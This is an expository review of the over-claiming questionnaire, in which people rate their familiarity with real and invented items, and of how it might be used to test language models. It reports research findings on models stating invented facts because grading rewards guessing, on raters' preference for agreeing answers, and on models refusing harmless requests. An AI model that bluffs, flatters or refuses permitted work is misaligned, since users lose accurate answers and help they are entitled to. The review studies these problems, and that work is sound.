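# Over-claiming knowledge of nonexistent items as a measure of self-enhancement in language models

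## The over-claiming technique and what it was built to measure

The over-claiming technique is a psychological test of whether people claim knowledge they cannot have. Respondents rate how familiar they are with each name or term on a list. Most of the items are real, but some are foils, which the researchers invented. Respondents who rate a foil as familiar are over-claiming. The psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Nadine Bruce introduced the standard version in 1990 as a measure of self-enhancement, the tendency to describe oneself more favourably than the facts warrant. Researchers can also give such a list to a language model. A model that claims to know an invented item may have something like a flattering self-image, may simply have made something up, or may have done something else. Few researchers have tried the technique on a model, so most of what is known about it comes from work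 on people.

One of the foils, "cholarine", appears on a page of physical-science terms with asteroids, alloys and photons. No such substance exists, so a student who rates his familiarity with it as 4 on a scale from 0 to 6 has rated it too high. He may be showing off, or he may sincerely believe that he is well read enough to have come across most things. He might also have misread "chlorine", or he might give generous ratings to everything. A single rating isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Psychologists who treat such ratings as a sign of self-enhancement do so because of how the ratings correlate, across many people, with other facts about those people.

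### Self-enhancement and the trouble with measuring it

Alicke and Sedikides (2011), in *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection*, define self-enhancement as a tendency to claim greater standing on some characteristic, or more credit, than is "objectively warranted". This is difficult to measure with a questionnaire because someone who calls herself brilliant is self-enhancing only if she is not brilliant, and her answers can't establish whether she is.

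Psychologists distinguish self-deceptive enhancement, an inflated self-description that the person believes, from impression management, which is inflated deliberately for an audience. The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), a widely used questionnaire, has a separate scale for each. UBC Sauder's page on the BIDR lists "I am a completely rational person" as a sample item from the self-deceptive scale and "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" as one from the impression-management scale. The flattering answer to the second is to deny it. One rough way to tell the two forms apart is to remove the audience. An overview from UBC Psychology, where Paulhus works, notes that self-enhancement persists when people answer privately and anonymously, and concludes that it involves self-deception rather than impression management.

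*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) finds fault with all the existing measures of self-enhancement before turning to foils. Desirability questionnaires ask about implausible virtues, such as never swearing, but some people really do never swear, and the questionnaires score their honest answers as exaggeration. The Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* page says that this confusion of style with content "has yet to be solved", and gives it as the reason for moving to over-claiming. Other researchers ask people to compare themselves with the average person and count favourable comparisons as inflation. This has the same defect, because many people are better than average at something and the method doesn't check who is.

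A better approach compares the self-rating with an outside criterion, such as an IQ test for self-rated intelligence or ratings by people who know the respondent for self-rated sociability. Paulhus and colleagues regard this as the most convincing of the older methods, but it takes more work because the researcher has to collect a second measurement, which may mean administering ability tests or coding hours of videotape. Statisticians also disagree about how to compute the gap, and some doubt that difference scores are reliable at all.

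A foil avoids most of this trouble. Because the researcher invented the item, the correct level of familiarity is zero for everybody, and the questionnaire alone is enough to check a claim.

### The questionnaire

Derek Phillips and Kevin Clancy first used the idea in a consumer survey published in 1972. They asked people how familiar they were with nonexistent products and similar items, and added up the ratings. According to *Do Phantom Questions Measure Social Desirability?* (Franzen and Mader, 2019), they did this to validate an existing desirability questionnaire, the Crowne-Marlowe scale. For years afterwards, few researchers were interested in false claims of familiarity for their own sake.

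Paulhus and Bruce turned the idea into a standard instrument, the Over-Claiming Questionnaire, which they presented at a Canadian psychology conference in 1990. It has 150 items in 10 categories. *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) reports that eight of the categories, including fine arts, life sciences and historical names and events, draw on the appendix to E. D. Hirsch's *Cultural Literacy*, which lists some 4,600 things he thought an educated American should recognise. Paulhus and Bruce added two more categories, on twentieth-century culture and consumer products. Each category has 12 real items and 3 foils, for a total of 120 real items and 30 foils. The physical sciences foils are "cholarine", "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax". Respondents rate each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

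Unlike the 1972 survey, this questionnaire mixes real items with foils, so each answer can be scored as one of four classes from signal detection theory, a method for studying how observers tell a signal from noise. Claiming to know a real item is a hit, and claiming to know a foil is a false alarm. Calling a real item unfamiliar is a miss, and calling a foil unfamiliar is a correct rejection.

A student who claims 110 of the 120 real items and 20 of the 30 foils has far more hits than one who claims 60 real items and 2 foils, but the second student is better at telling real items from foils because she almost never claims a foil. Signal detection formulas turn these counts into two scores. The accuracy index reflects how well a respondent tells real items from foils, and the bias index reflects how readily the respondent claims to know items, whether or not they exist. In the 2003 paper,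 over-claiming means a high score on the bias index. Paulhus and colleagues concede that counting only foil claims has more intuitive appeal, but they use all the answers because a person who inflates will presumably inflate on the real items too, and there are four times as many of those.

In a first trial with 44 students, accuracy correlated .48 with scores on an IQ test, and bias correlated .40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. The students got similar scores eight weeks later (correlations of .76 for accuracy and .80 for bias). Paulhus and Bruce also reversed the rating scale for one category to check whether high scorers simply preferred the high end of any scale. The reversal did not change how that category correlated with the others.

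### The four studies of 2003

The main evidence for the technique is a set of four studies, all with Canadian undergraduates, that Paulhus and colleagues published together in 2003.

In the first and most elaborate study, 137 psychology students met in 30 groups of four or five strangers for 20 minutes a week over seven weeks. At the end they rated themselves and one another. They also took a short IQ test and filled in the over-claiming questionnaire, the desirability inventory and the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, a standard measure of narcissism in the normal range, with items such as "I would make a great leader". Over-claiming was common. On average, the students claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils, which amounts to seven or eight nonexistent items per student.

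The table gives the main results as standardised regression coefficients, which run on roughly the same scale as correlations. Each coefficient shows the link between an index and a measure with the other index held constant. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Measure | Accuracy index | Bias index |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test | .52* | .17* |
| Narcissism | −.15 | .35* |
| Self-deceptive enhancement | .11 | .30* |
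| Impression management | −.15 | −.15 |
| Self-rated ability beyond IQ score | .13 | .25* |
| Self-rated personality beyond peers' ratings | .03 | .22* |

Students with a high bias index were more narcissistic and scored higher on self-deceptive enhancement, but not on impression management, where the coefficient was, if anything, negative. They also rated their abilities above what their IQ scores supported. Bias predicted how far group members described a student as someone who brags or is egotistical, with a coefficient of .35. This is perhaps the most persuasive result in the paper, because it does not rely on students' descriptions of themselves. The bias index predicted narcissism, self-deceptive enhancement and bragging at least as well as the two self-versus-criterion gaps did, although none of the differences were significant.

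There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The paper's subtitle describes the measure as "independent of ability", yet bias had a small but significant link with IQ. Paulhus and colleagues also remark, late in the discussion, that they kept foils because they "worked", meaning that they helped separate narcissists from non-narcissists. If so, some of the association with narcissism was built into the list. And a coefficient of .35 is respectable for personality research but leaves most of the variation unexplained. It supports conclusions about high and low scorers as groups, but tells us very little about the one student who gave cholarine a 4.

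In the second study, 239 students answered a 90-item version. Half read on the cover sheet, "Note that some of the items in this inventory do not exist." The other half read that some items were very difficult. The warning lowered claiming about equally for everyone, so narcissistic students still over-claimed more than the rest. Afterwards the researchers asked who remembered seeing the warning, and narcissistic students were more likely to say they had, whether or not it had been on their sheet.

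In *Reducing Overclaiming in Needs Assessments*, Jones, Calsyn and colleagues found that a warning had the same effect in a separate randomised experiment, which used fictitious agencies as foils. Giving some respondents a strategy for retrieving memories had no effect, which is mild evidence that over-claiming is more than a failure to search one's memory properly.

In the third study, 76 students filled in two short forms of the questionnaire, the first honestly and the second so as to make an impression "as positive as possible". Claiming rose markedly on the second form, even though everyone knew that there were foils. Narcissism correlated with bias at .21 under the honest instructions and .17 under the instructions to impress, or about .34 and .29 after a correction for the shortened tests. The honest form always came first, so practice could explain part of the rise, though Paulhus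 and colleagues point out that the known effects of repeating a test are much smaller than the shifts they saw. The result shows that over-claiming depends on the situation as well as the person, since people do more of it when asked to make a good impression.

Paulhus and colleagues used the fourth study, of 157 students, to address Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown's 1988 argument that flattering illusions are good for people. Bias correlated with better adjustment when the students rated themselves (.30 for self-esteem, .25 for resilience and .21 for a general self-rating), but not when two friends or relatives rated each student's adjustment (−.11, not significant). This is roughly what one would expect if the bias index measures a rosy view of oneself, since that view would also raise self-ratings of adjustment. As before, bias was related to narcissism (.19) and self-deceptive enhancement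 (.24) but not to impression management (−.06).

Paulhus and colleagues concluded that over-claiming is a form of self-enhancement and that "its nature is primarily self-deceptive". Their evidence was that students over-claimed on anonymous forms, with nobody to impress, and that over-claiming did not correlate with the questionnaire scales for impression management. They also concluded that it concerns competence rather than morality, since over-claimers exaggerate how clever and capable they are but show no particular tendency to exaggerate how kind or honest they are. The Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* page later added that bias correlates with narcissism only when respondents value the field in question, because someone with no interest in fashion, for example, would not think better of himself for knowing an invented designer.

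The same lab page says that any claim of familiarity above zero on a foil "represents self-enhancement". The 2003 paper is more careful. Its authors had preliminary evidence that bias scores depend partly on a general memory bias unrelated to narcissism, and they accepted that this component "adds noise" to the measure. They also raised the problem of cholarine themselves. Someone who has heard of chlorine may take the word for a misprint and say yes, while someone who has never heard of chlorine will not be tempted. In that case it is partial knowledge that produces the false claim, and vanity has little to do with it. They admitted that they did not know how often this happens. (Later work has made the worry more serious, with Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, among those who failed to find the link with narcissism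 and its relatives.)

### A language model as the respondent

How a language model is trained affects what its answer about cholarine could mean. In pretraining, the first stage, developers fit the model to a very large body of text, typically by having it predict each word from the words before it. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any passage. In post-training, the second stage, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of this stage uses rewards, with people or other programs scoring the model's answers and training making the high-scoring kinds more likely.

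Models that come out of this process sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state invented information as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example close to an over-claiming item. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

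Kalai and colleagues explain false answers separately for each stage of training. Some facts follow no pattern. A person's name does not reveal their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date from its training text cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions. This would hold even if the text contained no errors, because pretraining teaches the model to match the distribution of language, and wrong birthdays look just like right ones.

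Post-training has only partly fixed this. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers who select for high scores will therefore select for guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in a written exam. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, reports that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

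Grading may be only one cause of the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews an account in which the reward stage also contributes, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Instead of guessing, a model can abstain by saying that it does not know an item or cannot answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that, because models can abstain, hallucinations are not inevitable. Refusal training, which follows pretraining, teaches a model to abstain or decline in certain cases. One common method, described in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), is to write new training examples, or rewrite old ones, so that the target answer to a suitable question is an admission of ignorance. Another method uses rewards. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model by rewarding it for correct answers to answerable questions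 and, when a question had no answer, for saying so and identifying what was missing. The model abstained more on unanswerable questions and kept its strong performance on answerable ones.

Such training can fall short or overshoot. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites large evaluations in which current models still abstain poorly, and further fine-tuning can erode this ability. *AgentAbstain* (2026) collects evidence of the opposite problem, in which models refuse harmless requests because the wording looks dangerous.

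So suppose a model rates cholarine 4 out of 6. There are two main ways to read this.

On the first reading, the model over-claims much as Paulhus's students did. It has an inflated picture of its own knowledge, in some sense that would need to be defined, and its rating reflects that picture. We would then expect its claims to know nonexistent items to go along with other inflated self-descriptions, such as overestimates of how well it will do on a test.

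On the second reading, the rating is a hallucination or something close to one. The model claims to know "Cholarine" because the word looks like the name of a chemical, people who discuss chemical names are usually familiar with them, and training has rewarded confident answers over admissions of ignorance. This explanation doesn't require the model to have any view of itself. If it is right, whether a model claims to know a foil should depend mostly on how closely the foil resembles real terms and on how developers scored "I don't know" during training.

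The studies of people are not enough to show which of these readings is correct. The case for self-deception in students depended on anonymity and on comparisons across more than a hundred individuals. A model has no obvious equivalent of anonymity, since much of its training consisted of producing answers for someone else to score. It is also a single respondent, and a correlation needs many. The four studies do suggest useful comparisons, such as adding a warning about foils, an instruction to impress, or a second measure of inflated self-description. Foil claims were informative in the students because they varied with these factors, but we can't assume that a model's will vary in the same way.

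## What claiming invented items indicates in people

The four studies of 2003 linked over-claiming to narcissism and self-deception, but every participant was a Canadian undergraduate and the largest sample was 239. Other researchers have since looked for the same links in larger and more varied samples, often without finding them. They have also proposed other reasons why people might claim to know things that don't exist. People might lie to get a job, sincerely reason that they must know a finance term because they know a lot about finance, or be reminded of a real term. All of these could contribute to over-claiming on a single list of foils.

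### Self-enhancement

If over-claimers have an inflated view of themselves, they should also rate their personality more favorably than other people do and their abilities higher than their test scores justify. Ludeke and Makransky (2016), in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, checked for both gaps in 704 adults from the wider community. Neither gap was related to over-claiming. Over-claiming was also unrelated to self-deceptive enhancement, although that link had been one of the more consistent results in 2003. One of the over-claiming indices was modestly related to narcissism.

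The bias scores did correlate consistently, and sometimes strongly, with careless responding. Someone who works through a long questionnaire without reading it properly will tick some of the foils, and we learn nothing from those ticks about his opinion of himself. Carelessness might also have been hiding a real link between the scores and self-enhancement, but when Ludeke and Makransky controlled for it statistically, the results barely improved.

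The link with narcissism looks weaker in the larger samples. The correlation was .35 in the main 2003 study, but Keller and colleagues cite an online study of more than 1,500 people that found .12. That is statistically significant, but narcissism would then account for less than 2% of the variation in over-claiming. They also cite four studies, with 1,300 people in total, that found no meaningful correlation with a related personality factor. In *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019) list Grosz, Lösch and Back (2017) among several teams that did not reproduce the early pattern, along with others that did.

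In their own study, Keller and colleagues gave 168 people, mostly students, a list of 13 real mathematical concepts and three invented ones: "saturated number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". Of the participants, 64% claimed at least slight familiarity with one or more of the invented concepts. The correlation with narcissism was about .04 in size, which is close to zero. The study was too small to rule out a correlation as weak as .12, and the narcissism scale had only four items, but a correlation of .35 would probably have shown up.

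In *Testing Competing Claims About Overclaiming*, Goecke and colleagues (2020) tested whether over-claiming reflects self-enhancement, a bias in memory or judgement, cognitive ability, or creative engagement with unfamiliar terms. They compared 298 participants' claims about nonexistent terms with measures of intelligence, self-reported knowledge, creativity, personality and the ability to fake. They too found little or no overlap between over-claiming and self-enhancement.

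Some evidence does support treating over-claiming as a sign of self-enhancement. Tonković, Galić and Jerneić (2011) found that it was more closely related to exaggerating one's cleverness and status than one's virtue, which agrees with the 2003 conclusion that it concerns competence. The VOC-T, a short German vocabulary test with three foils among its 15 items, also did fairly well in its validation studies. Its bias index was sensitive to self-enhancement and, as it should be, uncorrelated with knowledge.

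The results of an online survey of 798 students at a German university are harder to interpret. The students completed over-claiming items, four social-desirability questionnaires, a narcissism inventory, a test of overconfidence and several other measures. The researchers used factor analysis, a method for identifying a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores. They expected to find a common core of positive bias, but none of the dimensions they found explained much of the variation in over-claiming.

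This could be good news, since the main complaint against desirability questionnaires was that they mix up bias with real personality, and over-claiming apparently does not. But a measure that is separate from everything resembling self-enhancement may be measuring something else. The individual correlations don't support the original theory either. Over-claiming correlated .35 with impression management and .03 with self-deceptive enhancement, roughly the reverse of the 2003 pattern.

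Defenders of the technique can cite the Paulhus Lab's point that people must value the field in question. A general list of academic terms may matter a lot to a psychology student and very little to an adult who left school 20 years ago. This difference could explain why the effect faded outside the original samples, but not why Ludeke and Makransky found carelessness instead. It also means a researcher can't assume the standard list measures self-enhancement in a new population.

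### Faking when something is at stake

Job applicants may have more to gain from claiming to know invented items, such as cholarine, than anonymous volunteers in a psychology study do. Dunlop and colleagues thought that differences in what people stand to gain could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether over-claiming is associated with faking. Bing and colleagues (2011) gave an academic over-claiming questionnaire to people making a hypothetical application to university, and found that over-claiming was associated with faking. Feeney and Goffin (2015) also used an academic questionnaire, but their participants were applying for an imaginary job in a shop, and they found almost no association. Knowing about academic subjects might help someone get into university, but it is unlikely to help them work in a shop.

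Dunlop and colleagues tested this idea with 252 adults in Australia and the United States. Each person answered the same questionnaires twice, once honestly and once as if applying to be a graduate accounts clerk. One list covered topics that independent judges considered relevant to the job, and the other covered the topics from Paulhus's questionnaire that they considered least relevant. Pretending to apply raised the bias index by 0.75 standard deviations on the relevant list and 0.43 on the other.

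The participants had also completed a personality inventory under both sets of instructions, so Dunlop and colleagues could estimate how much each person had made their personality look better for the employer. People who did this more also over-claimed more on the job-relevant list when applying (a correlation of .39). When the same people answered the list under honest instructions, the correlation was −.02. This is good evidence that over-claiming can be deliberate, and equally good evidence that over-claiming under honest instructions has some other cause.

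Real job applicants behaved similarly. Dunlop and colleagues wrote a questionnaire about firefighting and gave it to 519 people applying to be firefighters in Western Australia. Those who over-claimed scored higher on a social-desirability scale (a correlation of .24) and chose more of the most flattering answers on a personality inventory (.23). They also described themselves as more conscientious (.21), more extraverted (.25) and even slightly more honest and humble (.10). Among the 134 who reached an interview, over-claimers did more to promote themselves and ingratiate themselves with the panel (.21). These correlations are small, and some have innocent explanations. An outgoing person may score high on extraversion and talk himself up in an interview without faking anything. Still, the correlations are all consistent with self-enhancement, and they come from people seeking a real job.

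In a third study, online workers rated their knowledge of political terms for what they thought was ordinary research. Three weeks later, they could apply for a well-paid task that supposedly required political knowledge, and applicants rated the terms again. The researchers hired everyone who applied. Among the 259 who did the task, over-claiming had risen by 0.38 standard deviations. The task was to give opinions on eight political proposals, at a dollar each, and to skip any they did not know enough about. One of the proposals was nonsense. People who had over-claimed more in the application were more likely to give an opinion on it, even after controlling for their earlier over-claiming, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to give one.

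Few people in this study claimed to know the foils at either stage, which complicates the result. The bias index also counts claims about real items, so some of the rise may have come from people claiming to know real terms they only half knew. Dunlop and colleagues suggest that foil claims were rare because they had dropped 94 of the original 500 workers for failing attention checks. That explanation would fit the finding that carelessness produces a good share of ordinary foil claims.

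A later experiment on German university campuses reversed the design by using one general-knowledge list and varying the job. The 432 participants either answered honestly or imagined that they were applying to be a science journalist or a psychotherapist. The would-be journalists over-claimed more than the honest group by 1.14 standard deviations, and the would-be psychotherapists by 0.89. The difference between the two jobs was only 0.21. It was significant on a one-tailed test, which the researchers used because they had predicted its direction, but it would not have been significant on the more usual two-tailed test. Whether the knowledge suits the job probably matters, but in this experiment it mattered much less than applying for a job at all.

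This evidence does not show that faking explains over-claiming on anonymous questionnaires. Dunlop and colleagues note that over-claiming has had no consistent relationship with scales of conscious impression management in low-stakes studies. They think that self-deception or faulty memory still causes over-claiming in those settings, and that an incentive adds deliberate exaggeration.

### Inference from believed expertise

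People do not clearly remember every term they have met. A woman who sees "annualized credit" on a list may have only a faint sense of having read it somewhere, so she relies on what she believes about herself. She thinks she is good with money, so she infers that she has probably come across this financial term. This reasoning usually gives the right answer for real terms, but it fails here because the term is invented. She can make this mistake without being vain or dishonest.

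Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested this idea in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, counts 570 participants across the five studies. In one study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 specific terms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. Twelve terms were real, such as "Roth IRA" and "home equity", and three were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

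The next study compared several subjects, including biology, philosophy and literature. People who believed they knew a lot about biology over-claimed on biology in particular. Fradera reports that the link held after the researchers allowed for each person's overall confidence in their general knowledge. A general wish to impress, which might explain the earlier result, would not easily produce this pattern, and nor would careless ticking, because neither should vary by subject.

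Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning then warned some participants that part of the list was fictitious, which gave anyone who was showing off a reason to stop. Warned participants chose "never heard of it" more often, but self-perceived experts still over-claimed more than others did, on terms such as "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". The researchers concluded that impression management does not explain the link between self-perceived expertise and over-claiming. The warned group had only 49 people, so the study could have missed a moderate weakening of the link. However, Paulhus and colleagues had got much the same result when they warned narcissists.

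These results could still fit the self-enhancement reading. People who think they know more than they do are self-enhancing by definition, and the effect may just be confined to one subject at a time. The final study is harder to explain this way, because the researchers changed people's beliefs about their knowledge. They randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about very obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz gave people a higher opinion of their knowledge of American geography than the other two groups had, and made them more likely to claim familiarity with places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Random assignment should have spread vain people evenly across the three groups, so a lasting trait like narcissism can't explain the difference.

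The experiment leaves room for another explanation. An easy quiz about famous cities may make people feel expert, but it also has them recognise one place name after another, and they may go on recognising names out of habit. The hard quiz controls for having just thought about geography, but not for having just said yes many times.

In a follow-up, *When do people claim to know the unknowable?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2025) changed the items surrounding the foils and gave no quiz. According to the newsletter of the journal that published it, OBHDP (2025), people were more likely to claim invented finance terms such as "reversed index" when the list also contained well-known terms ("bond", "debt", "annuity") than when it contained obscure ones ("hurdle rate", "realized volatility"). The effect held across seven studies in a variety of contexts. The researchers traced it to people noticing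 that they knew the real terms, concluding that they knew the subject, and extending this to the foils. Since the foils were identical in both lists, a person's over-claiming score depends partly on how hard the rest of the questionnaire is.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, pooled 17 of their studies and found that people who actually knew more about a topic were less likely to claim nonexistent terms in it. They also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and manipulated expertise in an experiment. They call the protection "modest". It was greatest among people who considered themselves experts, who are the most prone to over-claim when they lack real knowledge.

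Other findings fit this account better than they fit narcissism. In Keller and colleagues' study, the people who claimed invented mathematical concepts were those who felt confident about solving mathematical problems (a correlation of .30). Keller and colleagues also cite work by Jerrim and colleagues on data from PISA, the international survey of school students, in eight groups of English-speaking students. There too, over-claiming about mathematics went strongly with overconfidence, and it was more common among boys and among students from better-off families. (Keller and colleagues did not find the gender difference in their own, mostly female, sample.)

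### False recognition

Someone who takes "cholarine" for a misprint of "chlorine" has recognised the wrong word rather than inferred anything about herself. Dunlop and colleagues, drawing on their earlier research, describe this as a "misfiring" memory trace, meaning that the person sincerely but mistakenly believes something new is familiar.

A foil can set this off without closely resembling any single word. Fradera gives the example of someone who knows "metabolic", "retrograde" and "complex", and so finds the invented "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" familiar. Cashmere, Oregon may be another case, since there is a real Cashmere in neighbouring Washington. Test designers make such mistakes likely because they choose foils that look plausible enough beside the real items for people to claim them.

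Müller and Moshagen argued in 2018 that over-claiming shares processes with hindsight bias, people's tendency, after learning an answer, to overestimate how well they knew it beforehand. The two errors are at least similar in form, because in both a person has to judge what she knew before the researcher showed her something, and she can no longer set aside what she has just seen.

If false recognition were the main cause, we might expect knowledgeable people to over-claim more, because they know more real words that a foil could resemble. Paulhus and colleagues raised this worry about cholarine. The evidence conflicts. Neuroscience News' *Are You Sure?* describes research in which people who knew more about a topic were almost twice as likely to remember incidents from it that had never happened. But remembering an event is a different task from rating a term, and on terms the pooled studies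 of 2024 found the opposite. Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judge more automatically, and that this goes with fewer false claims. Less knowledgeable people deliberate more, and may convince themselves that a term is familiar. Perhaps people who know chlorine well see at once that cholarine is something else, while people who half remember it from school confuse the two.

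The bias index can also reflect real knowledge, because a well-read person will claim more of the real items and so may score higher than an ignorant one who claims the same number of foils. In the German survey of 798 students, the bias index correlated at .38 with a test of general knowledge, and the scoring may explain part of that correlation.

Most of the evidence for false recognition in over-claiming is indirect. A more direct test would show the same people invented items that differ only in how closely they resemble real words. False recognition also does not easily explain some of the experimental results. Job applicants claim to know more invented items than volunteers do, even though an item like "cholarine" should look equally similar to "chlorine" to both groups.

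This is less of a problem if resemblance is only part of the explanation. In signal detection terms, a respondent has some feeling of familiarity with each item and says yes when the feeling passes a threshold. Resemblance to a real word would strengthen the feeling. Wanting a job, or believing that one knows the subject, would lower the threshold, and a warning about foils would raise it. Fradera's account of the work on expertise combines the two in a similar way, with confidence tipping people towards recognition when their memory is ambiguous. On this view, even one person's answer to one foil may have more than one explanation.

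### When people have to answer as well as rate

The usual over-claiming questionnaire only requires people to tick a familiarity rating for each item. A more demanding method is to ask them about things that never happened, such as an invented historical event, and see who answers. *Complementary Indicators of Knowledge Purporting and Their Validity* (2025) compared the two methods in 301 people, using "knowledge purporting" as a general name for the disposition to claim knowledge that one lacks. The study also measured the gap between how much people said they knew and how much knowledge they could produce.

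People who scored high on one of the three methods were only modestly more likely to score high on the others. The overlap should have been larger if all three measured one disposition. Much of the variation in scores was specific to the method, and the methods also correlated differently with participants' other characteristics. The researchers concluded that there may be some general tendency to claim knowledge, but that the choice of method affects the results more than it should. Someone who claims to be familiar with an invented treaty is therefore only slightly more likely than average to answer a question about another invented treaty.

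In *A Better Bullshitter Does Not Have to Be a Bigger Bullshitter* (Janičík and Čavojová, 2025), 390 participants rated ten concepts, four of them invented, and then explained the invented ones, which included "genetic autonomy" and "neural acceptance". Independent raters judged how accurate and satisfying each explanation seemed. People with better verbal ability and more flexible, original thinking wrote more convincing explanations. Over-claiming was not significantly related to how often people said they bullshit in daily life, that is, talk to impress without caring whether what they say is true.

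This last result is not very surprising, because a person who sincerely thinks she has heard of neural acceptance doesn't regard herself as bullshitting and wouldn't report it. The researchers asked everybody to write the explanations, so a fluent paragraph on genetic autonomy is evidence that its writer can make something up on request, but not that she believes genetic autonomy exists or would have claimed to know about it if she hadn't been asked to explain it.

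### What follows from a foil claim

Claiming to know a foil is an error, but identifying its cause takes separate evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on the cause. Dunlop and colleagues could attribute over-claiming to faking because they had the same people's answers with and without a job to win. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning could attribute it to people's belief in their own expertise because they had raised that belief in some people and not in others. Attributing it to self-enhancement would require evidence that people who over-claim more also have a larger gap between how they describe themselves and how they are. Ludeke and Makransky looked for this pattern in 704 adults and did not find it.

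## Choosing the items and wording the question

### The human questionnaire, unchanged

The simplest way to test a language model for over-claiming is to give it the questionnaire that Paulhus and Bruce wrote for people. Ann Speed of Sandia National Laboratories tried this in June 2023 with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) describes a set of personality and reasoning tests that she gave the model several times over about six weeks, typing in each item by hand. She thought the over-claiming questionnaire might detect the model's tendency to state false information.

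OpenAI's models kept responding that they were AI systems without feelings or opinions, which interfered with questions about personality. Speed therefore asked GPT-3.5 to "pretend you are not an AI model", and it agreed. It isn't clear how it then chose its answers, because it sometimes reported making up a persona with positive human traits and sometimes reported answering as it thought a person would. It got a perfect score on the over-claiming questionnaire on 1 June and again the next day, and Speed dropped the questionnaire from the remaining sessions.

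She also gave GPT-3.5 the BIDR, which has separate scales for self-deceptive enhancement and impression management. Compared with the average man, the model scored high on impression management and low on self-deception. In a student, these scores would fit the 2003 results, in which over-claiming correlated with self-deceptive enhancement but not with impression management. But GPT-3.5 also scored above the human average for narcissism in every session except one in which Speed had asked for a persona with negative traits, and a narcissistic student should have claimed some foils. The scores also varied between sessions. Speed suspected that the high impression management came from OpenAI's efforts to keep the model safe and agreeable. A version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safeguards scored 0 on that scale.

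The perfect scores on the over-claiming questionnaire are hard to interpret because GPT-3.5's training data could easily include journal articles that list "cholarine" and other foils and explain that they don't exist. Speed decided that this problem, known as contamination, was not a major concern because many of her tests were hard to find, and because the models' answers about whether they had seen some of her puzzles before had no relation to whether they solved them. The second reason is weak, since a model may not be able to report what was in its training data.

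Later evidence suggests she was too relaxed about it. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values and morality, but not on the over-claiming questionnaire. When they blanked out the key word of an item, the models restored it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. Most models were much worse at producing an item from its number alone. On average, their attempts were no closer to the real wording than a short definition of the trait.

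Han and colleagues also told models to aim for a particular score. GPT-5 missed the target by about 0.1 points per item, compared with roughly two points for random answers. Hitting the target may only require understanding the items, since a talkative person is obviously extraverted. Memory is a bigger problem with foils than with personality items, because a model that remembers that cholarine is invented has the correct answer, while remembering a personality item does not tell a model how to answer it.

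The questionnaire may also have been too easy. Paulhus and Bruce chose items to distinguish between students, and GPT-3.5 was trained on far more text than any student has read. Newer models claim to know many foils when researchers write new ones, so GPT-3.5's perfect scores were probably due more to the list than to any general caution in language models.

### Making new foils

A good foil is new but plausible. Jung and Gonen (2026) built the largest collection of foils so far, PhantomBench, to study whether models abstain when they should. Their method would also work for a familiarity test.

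The researchers make foils, or nonexistent items, from real terms in medicine, science and law. They replace half of the words in a term, either with words from other real terms or with blends of two words. To make a blend, they cut each word next to a common prefix or suffix, so that the result keeps some recognisable parts. For example, they blend "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For the names of events, places and creative works, they join a phrase that many real names share, such as "Methods in", to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Intelligent Human".

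They then check that nobody has used the result. Jung and Gonen searched for each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers with more than 2.6 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process). They tried four styles of capitalisation and discarded any candidate with even one exact match. Of 109,573 candidates, 31,001 had a match, and more than 5,500 of those appeared over a thousand times each. Recombining real terms evidently often produces other real terms, so a researcher who skips this step will end up with many real terms in the list. After thinning out overused name patterns, Jung and Gonen had 62,411 foils, of which 36,901 were terms and 25,510 were names.

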